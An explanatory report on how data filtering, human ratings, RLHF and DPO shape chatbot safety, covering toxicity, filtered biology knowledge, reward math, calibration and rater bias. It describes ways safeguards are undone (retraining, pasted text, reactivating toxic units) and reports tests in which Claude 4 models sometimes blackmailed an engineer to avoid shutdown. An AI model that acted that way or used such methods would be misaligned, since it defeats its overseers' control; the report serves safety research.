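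They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic, including a polite instruction in the prompt, ordinary training on example answers, and DPO, which trains a model directly on preference comparisons. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and hateful statements about 13 minority groups.

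| Treatment after pretraining | Clean model | Model with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic, though example answers made hardly any difference. DPO barely changed the clean model's score but cut the 4chan model's by almost half. On the prompts from Gehman and colleagues, the scores after DPO were 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the 4chan model. Strong steering made the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering and DPO did little damage. Adding more 4chan text did not always increase the benefit. Steering worked best with 10 per cent 4chan text, while the ToxiGen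 score after DPO was about the same at 15 per cent as at 10 and higher at 20.

Li and colleagues also checked the proposed mechanism. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers to separate texts that people had marked as toxic from the rest. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than for the clean one. The gain was larger in the few parts of the model where the classifiers did best, and steering acts only on those parts.

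The experiment is well controlled but small. A billion parameters is little by current standards, and Reflection trained Beam on about a thousand times as much text. It is not known whether 10 per cent would be the right share for a large model, or whether the few per cent already in an ordinary web collection would be enough. The experiment's reliance on Perspective scores is a greater weakness than its size. Welbl and colleagues had raters read the output of their detoxified models and found that most of the continuations with high Perspective scores were not toxic. In one heavily filtered model, 30 per cent of the outputs that Perspective counted as toxic contained the word "gay". Perspective also measures rudeness better than harm. It might give a low score to a calmly worded leaflet telling a religious minority to leave the street.

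### Why dangerous knowledge is different

In the same year, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got a much better result from filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They wanted to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, had undone earlier safeguards of this kind.

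O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages. Software first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from scientific papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A classifier could then examine the rest, so that the filter would not remove a page on ordinary biology just for its vocabulary. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of pretraining documents. The two-stage process used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training did.

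The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them with harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards.

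The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if a user pasted it into the prompt. An additional safeguard applied after pretraining prevented this, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining and pasted text combined.

Filtering durably removed knowledge of biology, while Li and colleagues got better behaviour by adding toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that both results can be right because knowledge differs from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in some way, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. Specialised knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of it. Rudeness needs no special facts, and a model can write the leaflet with a street name, a deadline and some everyday verbs, all of which appear in harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues' own tests fit this hypothesis. Models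 from another project, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give another reason why ignorance need not make a model harder to control. They removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using it as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents was far less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

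Rathi and Radford next trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with hidden words learned to refuse new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with deleted documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, and such over-refusal would make a chatbot very annoying to use. Rathi and Radford propose that a model can easily distinguish subjects that appeared in its training data from subjects that did not. This shortcut doesn't help with toxicity, because the words of an insult also occur in decent sentences.

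However, some dangerous abilities come from harmless text that a developer has every reason to keep, rather than from a small set of documents. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the 4chan researchers) tested this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. The researchers counted it as harmful to tell a user which drug would cause a given injury, but not to describe a drug's side effects. After they removed all the harmful statements, attackers could still get harmful answers about 31 per cent of the time by manipulating the model's reply and 43 per cent of the time by retraining it, because the model had learned what each drug does and could infer which one would cause a given injury. Removing every mention of an injury stopped nearly all of this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. The models were tiny and the world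 was artificial, so the percentages mean little outside it. But the same problem exists in real medicine, where a doctor who knows a drug's side effects also knows how to cause them.

### Rewriting the text instead

A developer can also keep harmful pages and change what the model learns from them. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). In one method, a language model rewrites a harmful page to keep the facts and explain why the behaviour is dangerous. For the worst pages, the language model writes a conversation in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses it. A third method scatters a special marker through harmful pages. When the trained model generates text, software can discard any draft after which the model is likely to produce the marker.

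For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the rewritten pages from the start, others received them after 20 or 60 per cent of the training, and one group received only safe pages. With ordinary text generation, the base models trained only on safe pages completed harmful prompts most often. Those that started with safe pages and received the rewritten ones after 20 or 60 per cent of the training did so least often. When software used the markers to discard drafts, introducing the rewritten pages from the start worked best.

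Sam and colleagues tested whether so many refusals in the training text would make models refuse everyday requests. Under ordinary generation, models trained on the rewritten text early complied slightly more often, though discarding drafts by marker raised refusals modestly. General abilities did not suffer. The models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text in total, so the experiment cannot fully separate timing from quantity, although more rewritten text did not consistently make a model safer.

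Li, Tang and colleagues went further and inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage in the training text. In their invented world, this cut the success rates of the two attacks to about 8 and 2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. The method also worked well with a larger model trained on real web pages, as long as the developer controlled how customers retrained and ran the model. Without that control, retraining on harmful examples defeated the method about 80 per cent of the time.

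### How much work filtering saves raters

Filtering can spare raters some work on narrow subjects. If a model knows almost nothing about a class of pathogens, fewer red-teamers need to try to extract that knowledge, though somebody still has to check what happens when a user supplies the missing text. Filtering saves less work on hatred and abuse. Even the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried left a 17 per cent chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from a harmless prompt. Filtering out threatening leaflets also doesn't teach a model to decline a request for one. Even Sam and colleagues, who had put refusals into the pretraining text, trained their models on further examples of refusals afterwards.

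People are doing less of the labelling for the filters themselves because language models now do much of it. O'Brien and colleagues used experts' labels for biology and a language model's labels for general text. Rathi and Radford relied on AI labels, and the safety scores in Sam and colleagues' training data came from a small OpenAI model. People are still needed to check the quality of these labels. Two specialists did this for Mendu and colleagues by checking GPT-4o's work.

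The 4chan result suggests that leaving more toxic text in the training data, or adding some, might make the finished model better behaved. However, the base model would produce more abuse, and raters comparing its replies would have to read it. No raters had to do this in Li and colleagues' experiment, because the comparisons they used for DPO came from a public dataset that an AI model had labelled.

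## How do ratings change what a model says?

Ratings change a chatbot's output in two ways. Labels on single passages train a safety classifier, which checks text entering or leaving the language model but doesn't change the model itself. Comparisons between replies change the model's parameters, making the kind of reply that raters preferred more likely. Training on comparisons can make abuse very rare but doesn't eliminate it, partly because of the mathematics of the usual training methods and partly because those methods leave some of the model's internals unchanged.

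### How labels train a filter

A simple classifier turns a passage into a list of numbers, x, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results. A last step squeezes the total into a probability:

P(toxic) = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights. The logistic function, σ, gives 0.5 for a total of zero, nearly 1 for a large positive total and nearly 0 for a large negative one. As in pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of a probability, in this case the probability the classifier gave to the rater's label. The training program adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of the penalties over all the labelled passages.

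In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built a classifier of this kind. They ran 561,808 online comments, which people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, through GPT-2 medium, a small version of GPT-2, and used the numbers in its last layer as x. They trained the classifier on 90 per cent of the comments, and it matched the human labels on 94 per cent of the rest.

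A developer can use such a score to delete a page from the training data, reject a user's prompt or discard a draft reply. Suppose a user asks for a note to leave on a neighbour's windscreen after a quarrel over parking. The base model writes a civil note 10 per cent of the time and an abusive one 90 per cent of the time. A classifier blocks 90 per cent of the abusive notes and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the civil ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the classifier discards 815 and lets through 95 civil notes and 90 abusive ones, so the user still gets an abusive note almost half the time.

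The same classifier works much better with a model that seldom writes abuse. If 90 per cent of the drafts were civil, only about 1 per cent of the notes that got through would be abusive. This is a good reason for a developer to change the model as well as filter its output. The filter also leaves the model's own probabilities at 10 and 90 per cent, so anyone who can run the model without the filter gets the old behaviour.

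### From comparisons to a score

To train the model itself, developers usually start from preference comparisons, and they need a way to turn "this reply is better than that one" into numbers. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score, r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend on the difference between their scores:

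P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose four of five raters prefer the civil parking note. The probability is 0.8 and the odds are 4 to 1, so the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Only the gap has meaning, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the raters' preferences exactly as well as 101.39 and 100.

Raters can't score every reply a model might write, so the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with 6 billion parameters that they had already trained on raters' example answers. They removed its last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for tokens, and trained it to give a single number for a prompt and reply. The training data was raters' rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and the loss, the quantity that training tries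 to lower, was:

loss = −average of log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the reply that the rater preferred and y₂ the one that the rater rejected. With the five raters' verdicts on the parking notes, a reward model that scores both notes equally has an average loss of 0.69. If it scores the civil note higher by ln 4, the loss falls to 0.50, its minimum. If the gap is 5, the loss rises to 1.01, because the model gives the civil note a probability near 1 and the one rater who disagreed adds a large loss. Minimizing the loss therefore requires an accurate estimate of how raters divide, as well as of which note most of them prefer.

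In practice, five people seldom judge the same pair. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so its reward model could learn how opinion was split only by training on similar pairs that different people had judged.

When a rater ranks nine replies, the ranking yields 36 pairs, and each reply appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together improved its predictions. It also saved computation, because the model had to process each reply only once instead of eight times.

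### Training the model on the score

RLHF uses the reward model in place of the raters. Software picks a prompt, the language model writes a reply, and the reward model scores it. The software then subtracts a penalty if the reply has become more probable than it was before training. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make replies that did better than expected more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this step, and no rater needed to read the replies.

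Training tries to make the following average as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen reference copy. The penalty weight, β, sets how much drift from the reference costs. The reference may be a base model, as in the parking example, but for InstructGPT it was a model that OpenAI had already trained on example answers.

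Developers need the penalty because a reward model has learned only from replies that raters compared. Its scores are unreliable for text that is very different from those replies, so training for high scores will produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons. The penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, where the scores are more reliable.

The average has an exact maximum, at which each reply has the probability

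π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the replies add up to 1. In other words, the ideal result of RLHF is the reference model's own distribution, with each reply multiplied up or down according to its score.

If the two notes in the parking example are the only possible replies, the base model's odds of a civil note are 1 to 9. A score gap of ln 4 multiplies those odds by e^(ln 4/β), or 4^(1/β). With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 16, the odds become 16 to 9, and the probability of a civil note is 16/25, or 64 per cent. With β at 0.25, the multiplier is 256 and the probability is 97 per cent.

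| Penalty weight β | Odds of a civil note multiplied by | Civil note | Abusive note |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 99.999% | about 1 in 117,000 |

Training stops at 64 per cent, even though a civil note always scores higher, because of the penalty. If the abusive note scores 0 and β is 0.5, an unchanged model averages 0.14 after the penalty. A model that always writes the civil note averages 0.24, because it has moved far from the base model and its penalty is large. A model that writes the civil note 64 per cent of the time averages 0.46.

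No positive value of β reduces the probability of the abusive note to zero, because multiplying a positive probability by a positive number cannot give zero. A lower β makes abuse rarer but also gives the reward model's mistakes more influence.

The result also does not reproduce the raters' opinion. Four in five of them preferred the civil note, but the model writes it 64 or 97 per cent of the time, depending on the penalty weight, β, that the developer chose. To get 80 per cent, the developer would have to set β to about 0.39. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and a real model has countless possible replies, but what it writes still depends on the base model's habits and the penalty weight as well as on the ratings.

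RLHF can also damage abilities that raters were not asked to judge. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model got worse at reading comprehension tests and at translating French into English. Raising the penalty weight did not fully fix this. Mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage worked much better, and raters liked the replies about as much.

### Direct preference optimisation

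DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, reaches the same ideal solution without a separate reward model. The formula for the solution also works backwards. If a model is the best possible one for some set of scores, its probabilities reveal the scores:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two scores, so this term cancels, which is fortunate, because nobody could compute it by adding up every reply a model might write. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

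loss = −average of log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

The training program shows the model a preferred reply and a rejected one, and adjusts the parameters so that the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was before training. The model doesn't need to write anything during training.

The parking example gives the same result. At 64 per cent, the civil note is 6.4 times as probable as in the base model, and the abusive note, at 36 per cent, is 0.4 times as probable. With β at 0.5, half the difference between the logarithms of 6.4 and 0.4 is ln 4. The loss is lowest at this value when raters prefer the civil note by four votes to one.

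If all five raters preferred the civil note, no finite gap would fully account for their votes, and the loss would keep falling as the abusive note's probability shrank towards zero. The penalty weight would no longer set a stopping point, so the result would depend on when the developer ended training. Raters are often unanimous when one reply is civil and the other is a threat, so the percentages in the table apply best to cases on which reasonable people differ.

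### What the ratings did in 2022

InstructGPT showed how much a small group's ratings could change a model. OpenAI found its contract raters, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them by testing how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

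The effect on toxicity was smaller and depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a safe and respectful reply, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers measured toxicity with the Perspective detector and human raters, who confirmed that the improvement came only with the respectful instruction.

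OpenAI had put helpfulness first while collecting training data, so the ratings taught the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. If asked for a leaflet threatening a religious minority, the model would probably have written a better one than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called this tendency to comply perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

The instructions given to raters also had unintended effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the distance between the two. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from telling raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. Raters would have favoured cautious replies, the reward model would have scored caution highly, and the language model would have learned to hedge even when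 the answer was obvious.

Anthropic tried to train for safety more directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues published a month later. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which training then treated as the rejected reply. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, since the safest reply to a doubtful request is often evasive and unhelpful. Bai and colleagues updated the models with new comparisons about once a week, so that raters judged the faults of a recent version.

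They also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the distance.

### What changes inside the model

Training might stop a model from writing abuse by removing the part that produces it, or by making the model less likely to use that part. To find out which, Lee and colleagues compared the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO.

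As this model processes a passage, it keeps a running state of 1,024 numbers and updates it in 24 layers. Each layer includes 4,096 units, and each unit has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The more closely the running state matches a unit's key, the more of that unit's value the model adds to the state. Some values make particular words more likely. Lee and colleagues treated the weights of their toxicity classifier as a direction and looked for the values closest to it in direction. One unit they found promoted obscenities, another promoted words such as "idiots" and "stupid", and another promoted "losers" and "filthy".

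To check that such units affected the output, the researchers subtracted one of the values from the model's last layer while it generated text. They gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. The output's average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO. Each training pair consisted of two continuations of a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was toxic text that the researchers produced by steering the model with the classifier. Raters compared none of these pairs, so human judgement influenced the model only through the labelled comments used to train the classifier. About 6,000 pairs were enough to lower the toxicity score to 0.208. The model's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was an obscenity before training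 and "work" afterwards.

DPO had barely changed any of the model's parameters. The units that promoted abuse were still there, with almost the same keys and values as before. But very small changes across earlier layers had together shifted the running state, so it matched those units' keys less closely and the model added less of their values.

Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the effect. They multiplied the keys of only seven of the toxic units by ten, which made those units respond to the running state again. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

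This helps to explain why a clever prompt or a little retraining can bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drift is responsible, since it favours many tiny changes over a few large ones, but they did not test training without it. The study also covers only one small, old model, and the toxicity it examines is mostly swearing. A politely worded threat may depend on much more of a model than a handful of units that promote rude words. The finding helped inspire an experiment in which Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to clean training data. They reasoned that if post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better for the model to have a clear representation of it.

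### Why confidence becomes less reliable

The mathematics of preference training may also explain why post-trained models become overconfident. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, but the probabilities at the ideal solution for RLHF don't match any frequency. With β at 0.25, the model writes the civil parking note 97 per cent of the time, which matches neither the web pages it learned from nor the raters' preferences. If training affects answers to factual questions in the same way, a modest preference for one answer can become near certainty.

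OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a loss of statistical calibration after post-training, and measurements from 2026 show the same in open models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It uses the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error rose from 1.7 to 26.4 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8 to 26.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The base models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors each. After post-training, the models gave many of their wrong answers with a confidence of 95 per cent or more.

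Newer experiments suggest that preference training contributes more to poor calibration than the 2023 study indicated, which attributed the problem to example answers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version trained with DPO was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on example answers were better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored good calibration in a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but it did not correct the cause of the gap.

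Human preferences can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence, however. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, where software checks the answers instead of raters. The models were very overconfident beforehand, with calibration errors above 0.3, and the training made the problem worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to the tests developers use, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

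### Beyond the conversations that raters judged

Raters can judge only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, so the value of their ratings depends on how well the model generalises from them. Early results were encouraging. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although it often replied in English to requests in other languages.

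Training on conversations has carried over less well to models that act on their own. In *agentic misalignment* tests, a model works as an agent in a fictional company, with tools such as email, and can reach its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the safety training had gaps. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. The researchers suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included science fiction about AIs that behave badly. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

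Kutasov and colleagues tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the tests. They had Claude generate the scenarios and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant behaved properly. The rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the training examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. They believe that the reward model was poor at identifying proper behaviour in these situations. A reward model can extend raters' judgement to new replies in a familiar kind of conversation, but these decisions were unlike those it had been trained on.

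Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1 per cent. But models trained on examples so close to the test did better on it without improving on separate audits of other misbehaviour, so a developer could easily mistake a narrow improvement for a general one.

A much smaller set of quite different examples did as well on the test and better on an audit. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice that followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories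 about well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Even adding descriptions of useless tools to existing chat exercises helped a little.

Kutasov and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized Claude models, and they warn that a rate of zero on their tests would not rule out misbehaviour elsewhere. Machines wrote nearly all of the new training text, so the results are better evidence about what training examples should contain than about who should produce them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on first. The same ratings may therefore have different effects on different models.

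Anthropic's interpretability team studies the internal workings of models. In the team's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training still often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes a rater's job harder, because a rater can reward or reject only what the model writes.

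Other work from 2026 gives more reason for hope about faults that researchers can define and measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and giving in to attempts to get around safety training. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour on a wide range of tests, but it did not release the scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own scenarios and reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models, but the effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their machine-written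 training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

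## Whose judgement does the model learn?

Raters often disagree about whether a text is harmful. The developer makes most of the decisions about whose opinion counts before training begins, by writing guidelines, choosing raters and deciding how to combine their votes. Raters' beliefs and backgrounds affect the labels, most clearly when the text is about race. But when researchers trained models on ratings from different groups, how they combined the ratings mattered more than which group had given them.

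### How many opinions become one label

The wording of a question affects how raters judge a text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The workers said yes 27 per cent of the time when asked whether a tweet was offensive to them personally, and 43 per cent of the time when asked whether it could offend anyone. A classifier trained on the second set of answers would be stricter than one trained on the first, even with the same tweets.

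The developer also chooses the raters. Ouyang and colleagues picked contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, which excluded some people who would have disagreed. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) notes that some makers of hate-speech datasets chose crowdworkers for their liberal views.

When several raters judge the same text, the developer has to merge their votes, usually by majority. Suppose somebody puts a note reading "You would be happier living among your own people" through a neighbour's door. One rater in five belongs to a minority that knows such notes well and always labels them as threats, while the rest always see tactless advice. If the developer draws three raters at random from a large pool, the chance that at least two of them label the note a threat is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 per cent.

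| Raters per note | Chance that the majority label is "threat" | Average share of votes for "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 20% |

Hiring more raters makes the minority's view disappear almost completely. Majority voting is meant to do this when the dissent is a mistake. Suppose every rater would call the note harmless on reflection, but each gets it wrong one time in five. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the middle column now shows the error rate, which is much lower with 25 raters than with three.

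The share of votes is 20 per cent in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the totals which case it is. In the first case the same people dissent every time, but the developer can see this only by recording who cast each vote.

A classifier trained on the individual votes would preserve the split, giving such notes a probability of about 20 per cent, for the same reason that a reward model learns how raters divide. But the minority's votes could still have no effect if the developer blocks only text that scores above 50 per cent.

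### A case that the guidelines did not settle

In March 2022 a rater in Kenya had to label an explicit story about a rape, according to *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine. She worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm that labelled text for OpenAI's safety classifier. At the start of the story the victim clearly did not consent, but later the victim began to reciprocate. The rater asked OpenAI's researchers whether the passage counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw records no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

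Sama's raters chose from a list of categories, which according to TheWrap included child sexual abuse material and erotic content. Such a list works when one category fits the whole passage. This story changed halfway through, and the rater had to choose a single category for it.

A more detailed rule could have settled the matter. If raters had to judge a passage by its worst part, they would label the story as sexual violence, and the classifier would learn to flag stories in which a victim comes to accept a rape. If they had to judge it by the ending, the classifier would learn that such an ending makes the rest acceptable. The first rule seems better for a public chatbot, but it might also lead the classifier to flag a survivor's memoir that describes confused feelings. The choice of rule depends on what the developer wants the classifier to do, so no definition of "sexual violence" can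 decide it.

OpenAI's calibration sessions were meant to settle how raters should label such passages. Without that guidance, a rater has to guess, and in the training data the guess looks the same as a label everyone would agree on.

### Dialect and raters' beliefs

Mistakes of this kind do little damage if they are random, but more if they consistently affect the same people. Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowdworkers had labelled for various kinds of abuse. Software estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

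The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. The Perspective detector, which many audits of training data rely on, showed a similar pattern. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent, though speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested classifiers trained on five collections of tweets and found the same bias in all of them.

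These comparisons assume that tweets in one dialect are on average no more abusive than tweets in another, as Sap, Card and colleagues acknowledge. That is harder to defend for the smaller collection, whose makers began by searching for terms from a hate speech database. An experiment with raters avoids the problem because everyone judged the same tweets, under instructions that differed by a few lines. Mentioning a tweet's likely dialect reduced the share of answers rating tweets in African American English as offensive to anyone from 42.5 per cent without it to 33.1 per cent. When raters were instead told to consider the author's likely race, the share was 30.1 per cent. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted only to avoid seeming prejudiced.

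In the 2021 study, Sap and colleagues examined how labels vary with the person giving them. They had 641 Americans answer questions about their beliefs and rate 15 posts, five of each kind: prejudiced remarks about Black people, harmless posts in African American English, and posts with swearing. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as much less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. That is a strong relationship for research of this kind, with the scale accounting for about a third of the variation in these ratings. Participants who thought hate speech harmful rated the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

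The results for dialect were far weaker. Racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating the posts in African American English as racist, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ in how offensive they found these posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats the findings on prejudice and dialect together as current evidence, although only the finding on prejudice is strong.

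In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Beliefs and ratings were linked in the same direction as before, but more weakly. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. On prejudiced posts, the scores matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs somewhat better (a correlation of 0.29, against 0.17 for the others). The researchers call this a pilot study, and the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

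### How much people disagree about chatbots

Tweets are short and come without context, so disagreement about them might not carry over to conversations with a chatbot. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had far more people rate each conversation than the three to five raters per item that most labelling projects use. In the main part of the dataset, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The researchers recruited for a balance of age and ethnic groups so that they could compare the groups' answers.

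A developer who wanted to hire the most consistent raters would choose different people depending on how agreement was measured. On a standard measure of reliability between raters, Latino participants agreed with each other most. By the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white participants agreed most and multiracial participants least.

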